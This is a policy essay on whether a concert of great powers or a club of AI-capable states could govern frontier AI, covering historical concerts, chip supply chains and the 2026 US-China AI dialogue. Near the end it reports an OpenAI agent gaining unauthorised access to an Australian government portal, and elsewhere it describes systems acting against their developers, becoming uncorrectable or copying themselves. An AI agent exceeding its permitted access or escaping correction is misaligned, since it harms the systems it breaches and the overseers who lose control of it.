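# A New Concert of Powers or a Club of AI-Capable States to Manage Frontier AI

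## What a concert and a club are, and who can build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and these companies depend on chips from even fewer factories. Governments and scholars have therefore asked whether a few states could manage the technology's dangers together, without waiting for every member of the United Nations to agree. Political scientists call such a group minilateral, meaning that it involves the smallest number of states that seems sufficient to solve a problem.

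A concert of powers is a small standing group of the strongest states, whatever their form of government, which consult one another and restrain themselves without binding rules. The model comes from nineteenth-century Europe, and modern advocates look back to it, including Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan in their 2021 proposal for a global concert. A club is a group whose members accept obligations in return for benefits that non-members do not get.

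### The Concert of Europe

After Napoleon's defeat, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to prevent any other state from trying to dominate the continent and to stop French-style revolutions from spreading. Their treaty of alliance of November 1815 committed them to meet at intervals and consult on whatever the peace of Europe required. In 1818 they admitted France, which they had recently defeated and occupied and which again had a king. The central understanding among the five was that none would redraw borders without at least consulting the others. They did not vote, and they had no permanent staff, no formal veto and almost no written procedure. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, thinks this informality saved the arrangement early on. When Prussia wanted Saxony during the peace negotiations, the other powers pressed it into giving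 way, which they could not have done if it had held a veto.

The members had different political systems. Austria, Prussia and Russia were conservative monarchies, while Britain, and France after its revolution of 1830, had more liberal governments. In 1820 the three eastern powers declared that they could use force to reverse revolutions in other states, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, refused to accept this as a general right. The two sides never settled the quarrel, but they went on meeting. A conference in London between 1830 and 1832 established Belgium's independence, which the eastern monarchies had at first opposed. Regime type still had some influence, and the powers protected old dynasties such as Saxony's more readily than republics such as Genoa, which a neighbouring kingdom absorbed.

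War among the great powers was rare for almost forty years, though scholars disagree about how much credit the Concert deserves, and some realists (theorists who explain world politics by power and self-interest) deny that it was ever more than rhetoric. Lascurettes dates the Concert's breakdown to the middle of the century. The revolutions of 1848 drove out Prince Metternich, the Austrian minister and the last of its founders in office, and brought in leaders who had to answer to public opinion at home. The Crimean War began in 1853 when Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire, and Britain and France joined against Russia the following year. Diplomatic conferences continued after the war ended in 1856, but the powers were no longer in the habit of settling the most serious territorial questions together.

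### Concerts, clubs and their neighbours

People are interested in this episode because it seems to have made great-power war less likely, and *Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics* (Humphreys, 2017) draws a general definition from that effect. A concert is an institution in which great powers, with no authority above them, recognise one another's standing and accommodate some of one another's interests to make war among themselves rarer and less severe, though they still compete. The definition separates a concert from an alliance, which is directed at particular opponents, and from hegemony, in which one or a few states set rules that others must accept. Humphreys also separates it from a security community, whose members no longer regard war with each other as an option.

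Humphreys expects concerts to deal only with security. By that strict definition, a standing group of powers that discussed AI would be a concert only to the extent that its members saw AI as a threat to peace between them, and a group that mainly set technical standards would not be one. In looser use, the word covers any small consultative body of leading states. Scholars disagree even about familiar bodies such as the G7, the group of large rich democracies, which Humphreys regards as a club but others have described as a concert in its early years.

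A club holds together because it offers a club good, a benefit that many members can share and from which they can exclude outsiders. In Europe's Schengen area, for example, members guard the outer border to a common standard, and people cross the inner borders without passport checks. A concert has much less to withhold, because its main benefit is the restraint of the other members. A club can also turn away a state that will not keep its rules, whereas a concert fails at its purpose if it leaves out a state strong enough to upset the whole order.

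Several other arrangements resemble concerts and clubs. A coalition of democracies admits states by their political system and aims to keep a joint lead over rivals. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), for example, urges democracies to build AI infrastructure together while they still have a chance to pull ahead. In a consortium, several states jointly own, govern and pay for a project to develop a technology, as China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States do with ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. An alliance binds its members to help one another against an attack. A treaty regime, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, rests on binding law and is usually open to any state willing to ratify it. A cartel is a group of producers that limit supply or competition to their own advantage, and the standard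 example is OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

| Arrangement | Who may join | What members owe | What they gain | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of powers | The strongest states, once the others recognise them as such | Consultation and restraint, without binding rules | A voice in major decisions and the others' restraint | No fixed penalty; the others stop holding back |
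| Club | States that meet the entry terms | Compliance with common rules | Benefits closed to outsiders | It loses the benefits |
| Coalition of democracies | States with the right political system | Joint policy towards rivals, such as shared export controls | A common lead and access to partners' technology | Partners press it and may cut its access |
| Consortium | States that contribute | Money, staff or equipment | A share of the results and of control | It forfeits its share, and the project may stall |
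| Alliance | States that the existing allies accept | Help against an attack | Protection | It can no longer count on protection |
| Treaty regime | Usually any state that ratifies | Binding legal duties | The same duties from everyone else | Formal complaint, then any sanctions that states can agree on |
| Cartel | Producers of the good | Limits on output or competition | Higher prices or a protected market | The others undercut it |

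Real bodies do not always fit in one row. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, when seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, started meeting after India had tested a nuclear device. It now has 48 members, who agree by consensus on guidelines for nuclear exports. Since 1992 the guidelines have ruled out major sales to any state without recognised nuclear weapons unless that state opens all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. The group looks like a club because members accept limits on what they sell and in return get a vote on the guidelines, news of which sales the others have refused, and some assurance that competitors will not make the sales they turned down.

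An outside buyer sees a group of producers restricting supply, which is also the definition of a cartel. Which of the two labels fits depends on who gains. If the limits slow the spread of nuclear weapons, outsiders benefit too, though they had no say in the rules. The cartel complaint has merit if the limits mainly keep newcomers out of a profitable trade. The same guideline can have both effects, so judging the group requires looking at its members' motives and how they treat particular applicants. In 2008 the group exempted India from the inspection rule after heavy American lobbying, and critics concluded that influence mattered more than principle. Enforcement is also weak. Russia sold fuel for Indian reactors in 2001 over the objections of most other members and kept its seat, which is closer to how a concert treats a defector than to how a club does.

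### Who can build frontier AI

American companies lead on most measures. Every model that topped the research group Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many test results, between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang gave a similar figure of six to nine months in *America and China*, an article in the Hoover Institution's magazine Freedom Frequency. These comparisons cover only models that companies have made available, so they leave out any unreleased ones.

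The size of the gap depends a good deal on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose put it only about two months behind. On a public set of hard science questions, the model scored 90%, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test, in which a model must rewrite software tools in a different programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competitors, but it fixed its tests in advance, and developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. The larger estimate therefore seems safer. Rankings also change within weeks. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot,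 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The Beijing company Z.ai also releases its GLM models this way, and they are among the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, and in October it estimated a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. A state or criminal group that cannot train a frontier model can therefore still obtain a comparable one some months later.

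The American lead is wider in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Using the same data, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are weaker models. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025, though its range for the number of smuggled chips is very wide.

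China cannot easily make up the difference at home. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the American company whose chips make up most of the world's supply. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and to older manufacturing methods. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's 2028 supply of that memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

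The physical supply chain depends on companies in a few places outside both countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, produce most of the high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are therefore AI-capable states for the purposes of these proposals, because their territory, firms or supply chains give them influence over who can build frontier AI, although none of them has a leading model of its own.

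The old idea of great powers is therefore an awkward guide to membership. Lascurettes belongs to a study group that chose members for a modern global concert by size, wealth, military spending and similar indicators. Its shortest list has ten members: Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The list leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, and includes the Netherlands only as part of the European Union. Such a group could represent most of the world's population and still lack the states that control the chips.

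Companies, not governments, own most of the world's AI compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Private developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide what to train and when to release it, within the limits of national law. When the American government makes a promise about frontier AI, it is therefore largely promising what it will make these companies do.

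### Why states might need to cooperate

The usual case for cooperation starts from accidents, misuse and races. In an accident, a system acts against its developer's intentions, and in the worst case it is too capable for people to correct. The damage might cross borders, but the country where the developer works decides how much testing the system gets, so other governments bear part of the risk without a say in that decision.

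Misuse crosses borders even more clearly, because someone in one country can use a model from another to break into computers in a third. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned fixes for Firefox security flaws into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. A government that regulates only its own companies cannot control a model like this once people elsewhere have downloaded it.

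Races make both dangers worse. A government or company that slows down for safety risks losing ground to a rival that does not, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer a slower pace. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this point and treats the rewards of competition as the main obstacle to any global rules.

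Cooperation also requires the leading states to fear some of the same things, and to some extent they do. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, a worry that American officials share. But Chen also listed threats to China's political and ideological security, including false rumours spread with AI-generated video, and few democratic governments would help Beijing police political speech. A first agreement therefore looks easier to reach on criminal hacking than on anything that touches on censorship.

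The Carnegie Endowment researchers doubt that any single body could handle all of this, and expect overlapping institutions, some open to every state and others small. They give three reasons a small group might work better: its members share values, have the relevant capabilities, or can move faster. For frontier AI, a group chosen for capability would include China, while one chosen for shared values, as most Western governments understand them, would not.

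## Proposals for a new concert of great powers

Scholars have tended to propose new concerts when the balance of power seemed to be changing. Humphreys lists several proposals from the early 1990s, as the Cold War was ending, including a 1991 article in which Charles and Clifford Kupchan proposed that the major powers lead a security organisation open to every European state. In the 2010s Harald Müller, Carsten Rauch and their colleagues at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt developed a global version, which they hoped would lower the risk of war as China and other countries rose. Governments adopted none of these plans.

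The best-known recent proposal is *The New Concert of Powers* (2021), a Foreign Affairs essay by Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and Charles Kupchan, a Georgetown University professor who had served on the National Security Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama. The essay described a body that would choose its members by power and treat democracies and dictatorships as equals.

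### The 2021 design

The six members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together accounted for about 70% of both the world's economic output and its military spending. Haass and Kupchan preferred the EU to its largest states because Europe's influence depends on its members' combined resources. Germany spent about $40 billion a year on defence, while the EU as a whole spent nearly $300 billion. They included Russia, whose economy was smaller than Brazil's or Canada's, because of its nuclear weapons and influence abroad.

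Each member would send a permanent representative, at least as senior as its ambassador to the United Nations, to a headquarters outside the members' territory, perhaps in Geneva or Singapore. A small secretariat would support them, the chair would rotate annually, and leaders would hold regular and emergency summits. The African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Organization of American States would also keep delegations at the headquarters. They would help shape the agenda but join the members' meetings only when a topic concerned their region. For a dispute in the Middle East, the six might invite the Arab League, Iran, Israel and Turkey.

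Members would talk in private and seek consensus, without votes, vetoes or binding duties. A member that disliked an initiative could stay out of it without blocking it, as Britain did when other powers put down revolts in Naples and Spain in the 1820s. A member could also act alone if it thought its vital interests were at stake, but only after exploring alternatives. The others would then coordinate their response. The concert would favour existing borders and oppose using force to change them or to topple governments without an international consensus. It would leave operations to other bodies, such as the UN for peacekeeping, the International Monetary Fund for emergency loans and the World Health Organization for disease.

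Haass and Kupchan mention AI once, in a list of technologies that need international rules, alongside cybersecurity, 5G networks, social media and virtual currencies. They write that such matters often fall between existing institutions and that a concert could oversee them. *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, their shorter version for newspapers, published by Project Syndicate, mentions norms for cyberspace but not AI. Their division of labour also fits AI poorly. The six could agree that no company should release a model with certain hacking skills, but AI has no equivalent of the IMF or the WHO to carry out the agreement, so each government would have to enforce it on its own companies.

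### The case for a concert

Haass and Kupchan start from the premise that power is spreading out from the West, so neither the United States nor China will be able to run the world alone. Kupchan later wrote in *Between Two Orders* that the United States and its democratic allies produced almost 70% of the world's output after the Cold War, and that he expects Western democracies to produce less than 40% by 2060. The Indian analyst C. Raja Mohan disputes the premise in *The Multipolar Delusion* (2026), complaining that people treat the spread of power as self-evident and seldom examine it.

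Power in frontier AI is much more concentrated than economic output would suggest, and only two of the six proposed members, the United States and China, have companies at or near the frontier. Taiwan and South Korea would have no seat despite their chip factories, and China would almost certainly object to a seat for Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. Haass and Kupchan reject the idea of the United States and China jointly managing world affairs, because the two would struggle to manage even the Asia-Pacific and much of the world would not follow them. This objection is weaker for AI, because the two governments have authority over nearly all the companies at or near the frontier.

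The argument also depends on rivals with different political systems having enough in common. Haass and Kupchan point out that the six produce roughly 65% of greenhouse gas emissions and would include the right parties for talks on the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes. Members would accept their differences over democracy and political rights but could still criticise one another in public.

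*A New World Order* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, objects on historical grounds that world orders have existed only when one power, or a group of like-minded powers, was overwhelmingly strong, as with the Mongol Empire, European imperialism and the United States after 1945. The members of the Concert of Europe quarrelled over revolution and the rights of kings, which makes it look like a counterexample, but they may have been more alike than those quarrels suggest. Lascurettes, in a paper for RAND, explains the Concert partly by the way institutions help selfish states reach common goals, and partly by a shared identity that grew out of the powers' dealings with one another. If he is right, regular meetings can produce some of the like-mindedness that a concert needs, which counts in favour of a standing body. But the Concert began after more than twenty years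 of war, and today's great powers have no comparable disaster behind them to make them cautious.

Domestic politics may be harder to set aside than Haass and Kupchan suppose. Beijing's wish to police AI-generated rumours is one example. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study traces the return of great-power rivalry to about 2007, when Vladimir Putin attacked American policy in a speech in Munich. It argues that nationalist opposition to the existing order became more disruptive once it was tied to a particular type of regime.

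Haass and Kupchan also argue that a small, informal body would work better than the UN. The Security Council still gives vetoes to the leading powers of 1945, and its public sessions encourage speeches aimed at domestic audiences. G7 and G20 summits are too infrequent, and officials spend much of their effort on the wording of closing statements. When covid-19 spread in early 2020, the G7's leaders did not hold a video call about it until mid-March. Haass and Kupchan argue that representatives who met every day would know and trust each other better, and that a permanent secretariat would build expertise that temporary groups lack.

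Hashmi (2026), in *The case of a global concert*, a column for the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, compares two Asian regional associations. ASEAN cannot compel its members to do anything, but decades of regular meetings have given them a habit of consulting each other. The South Asian association SAARC was also voluntary, but it held its summits irregularly and stopped holding them when relations soured. Hashmi suspects that continuity matters more than enforcement. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because poor relations may have caused the irregular meetings rather than resulted from them. SAARC includes India and Pakistan, whose hostility would have made any schedule of meetings hard to keep, and ASEAN has had no rivalry as bitter.

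Informal restraint also requires that members can tell when one of them breaks an understanding. The powers of 1815 could see an army cross a border, but a government cannot easily see what a rival's laboratory is training. An informal understanding about AI would therefore be harder to rely on than one about territory, even among the same states.

### Whether the members are satisfied powers

Haass and Kupchan explicitly required that no member be "a revisionist power bent on aggression and conquest". They thought the Concert of Europe had worked in large part because its members were broadly content with the borders of 1815. They knew that Russia had seized land in Georgia and Ukraine and that China was building military facilities on disputed islands, but judged that neither was yet committed to wholesale expansion. If a member became an aggressor that routinely threatened the others'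 interests, the others would expel it and unite against it.

Eleven months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in September 2022 it declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Russia now fails the condition, but the expulsion rule would probably not have removed it. Ukraine was not one of the six members, so China or India could have argued that Russia was not threatening any member. The concert would have had no votes, so the other five would have needed a consensus to expel Russia. When the UN General Assembly deplored the invasion in March 2022, the United States, Japan and every EU country voted in favour, while China and India abstained and then bought more Russian oil.

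Existing bodies differ in the same way. The other members of the G8 suspended Russia in 2014 after it seized Crimea, which they could do because all seven were democracies that agreed about what had happened. The G20, which includes China and India, kept Russia as a member. Expulsion therefore seems to work mainly among states that already share a position, and a concert deliberately brings together states that do not. Expelling Russia from a concert would also have removed a country that Haass and Kupchan wanted to include because it could cause so much trouble outside.

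Their best defence is that a concert might have prevented the war. In the Project Syndicate version, they suggested that one founded after the Cold War could have eased the dispute over NATO's enlargement and kept Russia from seizing land in Georgia and Ukraine. Nobody can test this, and the months before the invasion give reason to doubt it. Russia published its demands in December 2021, and American and Russian officials discussed them in Geneva the following month, so each side knew the other's stated red lines when Russia attacked. A defender could answer that a few weeks of crisis talks are a poor substitute for years of daily contact.

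By January 2026 Kupchan had stopped describing Russia and China as satisfied. In *The World in the Interregnum*, Kupchan (2026) writes that they are "openly seeking to overturn" the liberal order, which they see as a cover for Western dominance. He still wants to work with them, in an order that makes more room for different values and forms of government. Such an order would not satisfy a government that wants its neighbour's land, though it might satisfy one that objects to Western rules.

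A body with a narrower purpose might not need satisfied members. The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Similarly, Russia could still want to keep AI hacking tools away from criminals who might attack Russian banks, even while at war in Ukraine.

Dissatisfaction with the status quo becomes a problem again if the group tries to limit who may build what. The United States, which uses export controls to protect its lead, might accept a concert that froze the present distribution of chips and models, much as the powers of 1815 froze Europe's borders. China is trying to catch up and would have little reason to join.

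### Several concerts instead of one

Kupchan's *Bringing Order to Anarchy* (2026), published in October, proposes a network of concerts instead of a single one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New CFR Book by Charles A. Kupchan Provides a Guide*, regions would take on more of the work of keeping order, and steering groups of great powers, both democratic and autocratic, would oversee global governance. In the version Kupchan published in *Foreign Policy*, as Hashmi describes it, representatives would meet daily in one city, with smaller concerts for flashpoints such as Ukraine and Iran. The plan again has no charter or binding commitments.

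A network of concerts suits AI better than a single six-member body. A concert on frontier AI could have its own membership, and a state's conduct in a border war would not automatically decide whether it had a seat. One advantage of a single body with a broad agenda is that members can more easily trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another.

Kupchan says little about what such a group would do. In an interview with his university, Georgetown SFS's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he talks about AI mainly as a threat to service jobs. He counts himself among the professors who know diplomacy well but have "scant exposure to AI", and says people with technical knowledge tend to know less about geopolitics.

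The 2021 proposal has been followed by the war in Ukraine and by the attack on Iran that the United States and Israel launched in late February 2026. The fighting in Iran spread to Lebanon and the Gulf. The concert's rules would have discouraged such an attack, but the exception for vital interests would have left Washington free to launch it. Many states now avoid taking sides. Kupchan's examples are India, Turkey, Brazil, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, most of which would have had no seat of their own under that proposal.

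In the Georgetown interview he also says that the bipartisan agreement behind American foreign policy has collapsed, so policy swings widely when power changes hands in Washington. These swings are a serious problem for a body that relies on mutual restraint and has no treaty to outlast an administration. If China held back a model release in return for American restraint, it could not be sure that the next president would continue the arrangement.

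Some writers have continued to propose ways for the great powers to cooperate despite the wars of the 2020s. Two years into the war in Ukraine, Latham (2024) called for institutions that reflect the real distribution of power in *A 'Concert' for a new era*. Thomas Graham, a former White House official responsible for Russia, proposes a looser relationship than a concert, which he calls competitive co-existence, in *America's grand strategy for a multipolar world* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026). The United States would stop trying to transform rival powers, accept that they have legitimate interests, and cooperate on some dangers while competing hard in fields such as AI. Graham treats rivalry as permanent. His approach would suit dissatisfied powers, but it would also lead them to expect less restraint from one another.

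### Trump and the great powers

Before 2025, the main debate about global institutions was about how much control Western-led bodies such as the G7 should share with rising powers. *Whose rules* (Kuok and Yeo, 2026) argues that Donald Trump has changed that debate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Reorders* notes that the National Security Strategy his administration released in late 2025 was more critical of European allies than of Russia and asserted American influence over the Western Hemisphere.

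In December 2025 the American news site Defense One reported that a longer, unpublished version of the strategy proposed a "Core 5" of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. According to the report, the five would hold regular summits on set themes, as the G7 does, starting with security in the Middle East. The White House denied that any other version of the strategy existed. If the report was accurate, the group would have had the same members as the 2021 concert, minus the European Union, whose regulators have more influence over AI companies than most governments do.

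Stacie Goddard, an American political scientist, had already compared Trump's diplomacy to a concert in a 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs. She argues that the United States settled on competition with China and Russia during his first term and largely kept to it under President Biden. In his second term, she writes, Trump has turned to great-power collusion, in which a few strong leaders manage the world together and impose their arrangements on everyone else. Haass and Kupchan's design differs on paper because it protects existing borders and gives regional organisations a voice. But nothing in it is binding, so the other members would have no rule to enforce if the strongest preferred to divide the world among themselves.

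The results of Trump's approach have so far been poor. Drezner (2026), in *So How Is The Concert of Trump Going?*, asked in September what the United States had gained by courting Moscow and Beijing at its allies' expense. China, which buys 90% of Iran's oil, refused to help with American sanctions. At a G20 finance meeting to which Washington had invited Russia's finance minister, China's refusal to agree on trade prevented a joint statement. Putin promised to continue his war and his support for Iran. Drezner is judging a series of bilateral gestures, with no standing body or agreed norms behind them, so his evidence does not refute Haass and Kupchan, though it does count against the simpler idea that rivals will cooperate once Washington treats them as great powers.

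### Who would accept it

Stewart Patrick, who worked under Haass at the Council on Foreign Relations, published one of the first replies to the 2021 essay, *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*. He agreed that the argument looked compelling at first, since climate change, nuclear proliferation and cybersecurity all demand cooperation among powers with different regimes. But he thought its simplicity was deceptive, called the nostalgia for the nineteenth century misplaced, and warned that a concert could create more problems than it solved. In Australia, the scholar Coral Bell had proposed a concert in her essay *The End of the Vasco da Gama Era*, and a later reviewer for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, called the idea "deeply problematic".

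The Italian foreign-policy site Aspenia Online gives more specific reasons for doubt. Countries such as Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey and Indonesia would have to accept a lower rank than the six, and middle powers have objected to such arrangements before. When Franklin Roosevelt wanted a few great powers to police the world after the Second World War, Canada and Australia were among the loudest critics. American politicians and officials would also resist, because they would have to treat autocracies as equals.

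Haass and Kupchan concede that their format reinforces hierarchy, and say they deliberately gave up broad representation for effectiveness. States outside the concert would keep their influence in the UN, and members could admit new states by consensus. They also deny that a concert would approve spheres of influence. They answer most objections, though, by arguing that the alternatives are worse. A concert, they write, "wins not because of its perfection but rather by default", since the UN is too unwieldy, the West can no longer spread its own order, and China has neither the capability nor the ambition to lead one.

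This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because governments do not have to choose one body to keep order everywhere. The Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending U.S. Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) treats the concert as one of several models, alongside universal institutions and clubs of democracies. Governments can use different models for different AI problems. A concert's particular advantage would be regular contact between Washington and Beijing, but this would be of little use unless both sent officials who could make commitments on behalf of their country's AI companies.

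## Great-power talks on AI measured against the idea of a concert

In 2023 two pairs of authors proposed that the leading powers manage AI much as earlier generations had managed borders and missiles. In 2026 the United States and China began official talks on AI. How close each effort comes to a concert can be judged by four features: membership based on power, regular consultation, mutual restraint, and acceptance of the other members as legitimate.

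### Arms control and three new bodies

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs in October 2023. Kissinger had written his doctoral thesis on the founders of the Concert of Europe and had helped negotiate the first Soviet-American limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972. He and Allison argued that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutions and computing capacity to train the most advanced models, so the two countries had a short time to agree on guidelines.

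Under their plan, President Biden and President Xi Jinping would begin by telling each other how they saw the dangers and what their governments were doing to prevent catastrophic uses and keep their own companies from exporting the risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them before later rounds. In the longer run, the world would need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

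Like a concert, the plan brings the great powers together to consult, but it leaves most of the restraint for later. Kissinger and Allison knew that the nuclear comparison was imperfect, because private companies build AI, models are easy to copy, and the technology changes faster than negotiators can agree on rules. Compliance is also harder to check, because satellites could count missile silos in 1972 but cannot show what a data centre is training.

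In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) proposed three institutions. Ian Bremmer runs the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of AI at Microsoft, was then running the start-up Inflection AI. The first institution, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would have scientists regularly assess what AI can do, forecast risks and set out policy options, so that governments could negotiate from the same facts. Such a panel has no power over anyone and gains credibility from including many countries, so it is not a concert. The UN General Assembly created one in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections.

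The second institution is the closest of the three to a concert. In Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), the founders are the United States, China and their largest technology companies, and they aim to stop the uncontrolled spread of systems that could lead to war or undermine governments. They would apply the monitoring methods of Cold War arms control to advanced chips and data centres. Bremmer and Suleyman suggested that a third party might propose and police some of the limits. The institution would resemble the concert of 1815 in its membership, but the members of that concert never let anyone inspect them.

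A Geotechnology Stability Board would deal with crises. It would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate their responses. The AI board would work directly with the largest companies, and if someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, it could take the model down or direct national authorities to do so. The Financial Stability Board has much less power, because its charter creates no legal obligations.

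A takedown would also come too late for copies people had already downloaded. Bremmer and Suleyman expected open versions of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals. Open versions now follow within months, so the board would have far less time to prepare for each new capability.

The two authors wanted rules that left no gaps anywhere and that states would find easy to join and hard to leave. This is closer to a club meant to include every state than to a concert. They conceded that Washington and Beijing each feared the other's lead more than the technology itself, but hoped that the prospect of AI systems copying themselves beyond anyone's control would change that.

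### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under Biden. That November Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the subject. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed more doubt that the new channels for consultation would achieve much. Over the following months, each side suspected the other of using safety concerns to gain an advantage. Trump called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese state-backed media accused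 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of spreading similar fears to help the United States.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the United States and China then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They published separate texts, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange "will occur by November 2026". The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and placed the next exchange "in November 2026".

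The difference in name is more revealing. Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence", so a foreign reader could easily think, wrongly, that the American title refers only to machines that surpass people. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. If the two governments cannot publish matching accounts of what to call the technology, they will find it harder to do so for a limit on it.

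Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. It probably took place the weekend before the summit, when the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel in those meetings and has since been its main public advocate.

The channel is less clearly defined than the Cold War nuclear arrangements between Washington and Moscow, though some commentators have compared it to the "red telephone". In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Bessent has asked only that either side be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models.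 Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count, and by mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

An incident in June shows why the threshold matters. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. China was not the victim, but the agent might have tried a Chinese site next, so a Chinese official would reasonably want to know. The American government could warn China only after OpenAI had told it about the incident, so the channel between the two governments also needs a rule requiring companies to report.

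A crisis channel for AI also needs someone to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. An AI channel will be most useful at a similar moment, when one side suspects that an intrusion into its networks was deliberate and the other wants to explain that a model acted without instructions.

### Shenzhen

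Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Bessent did not mention a session of the dialogue when he described the trip's results on his return, and the official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting does not record one. Officials may have met without publicity, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the round. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods or a definition of an incident.

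Bessent did report an agreement on military AI, but he described it to CNBC in three different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then of AI that must not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later of launching no "major military operation" without a human involved.

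Warships already carry guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. A rule covering any military decision would forbid this, while a rule covering only major operations would allow it. It is unclear whether the narrower rule would cover cyberattacks, which can do great damage without looking like an operation.

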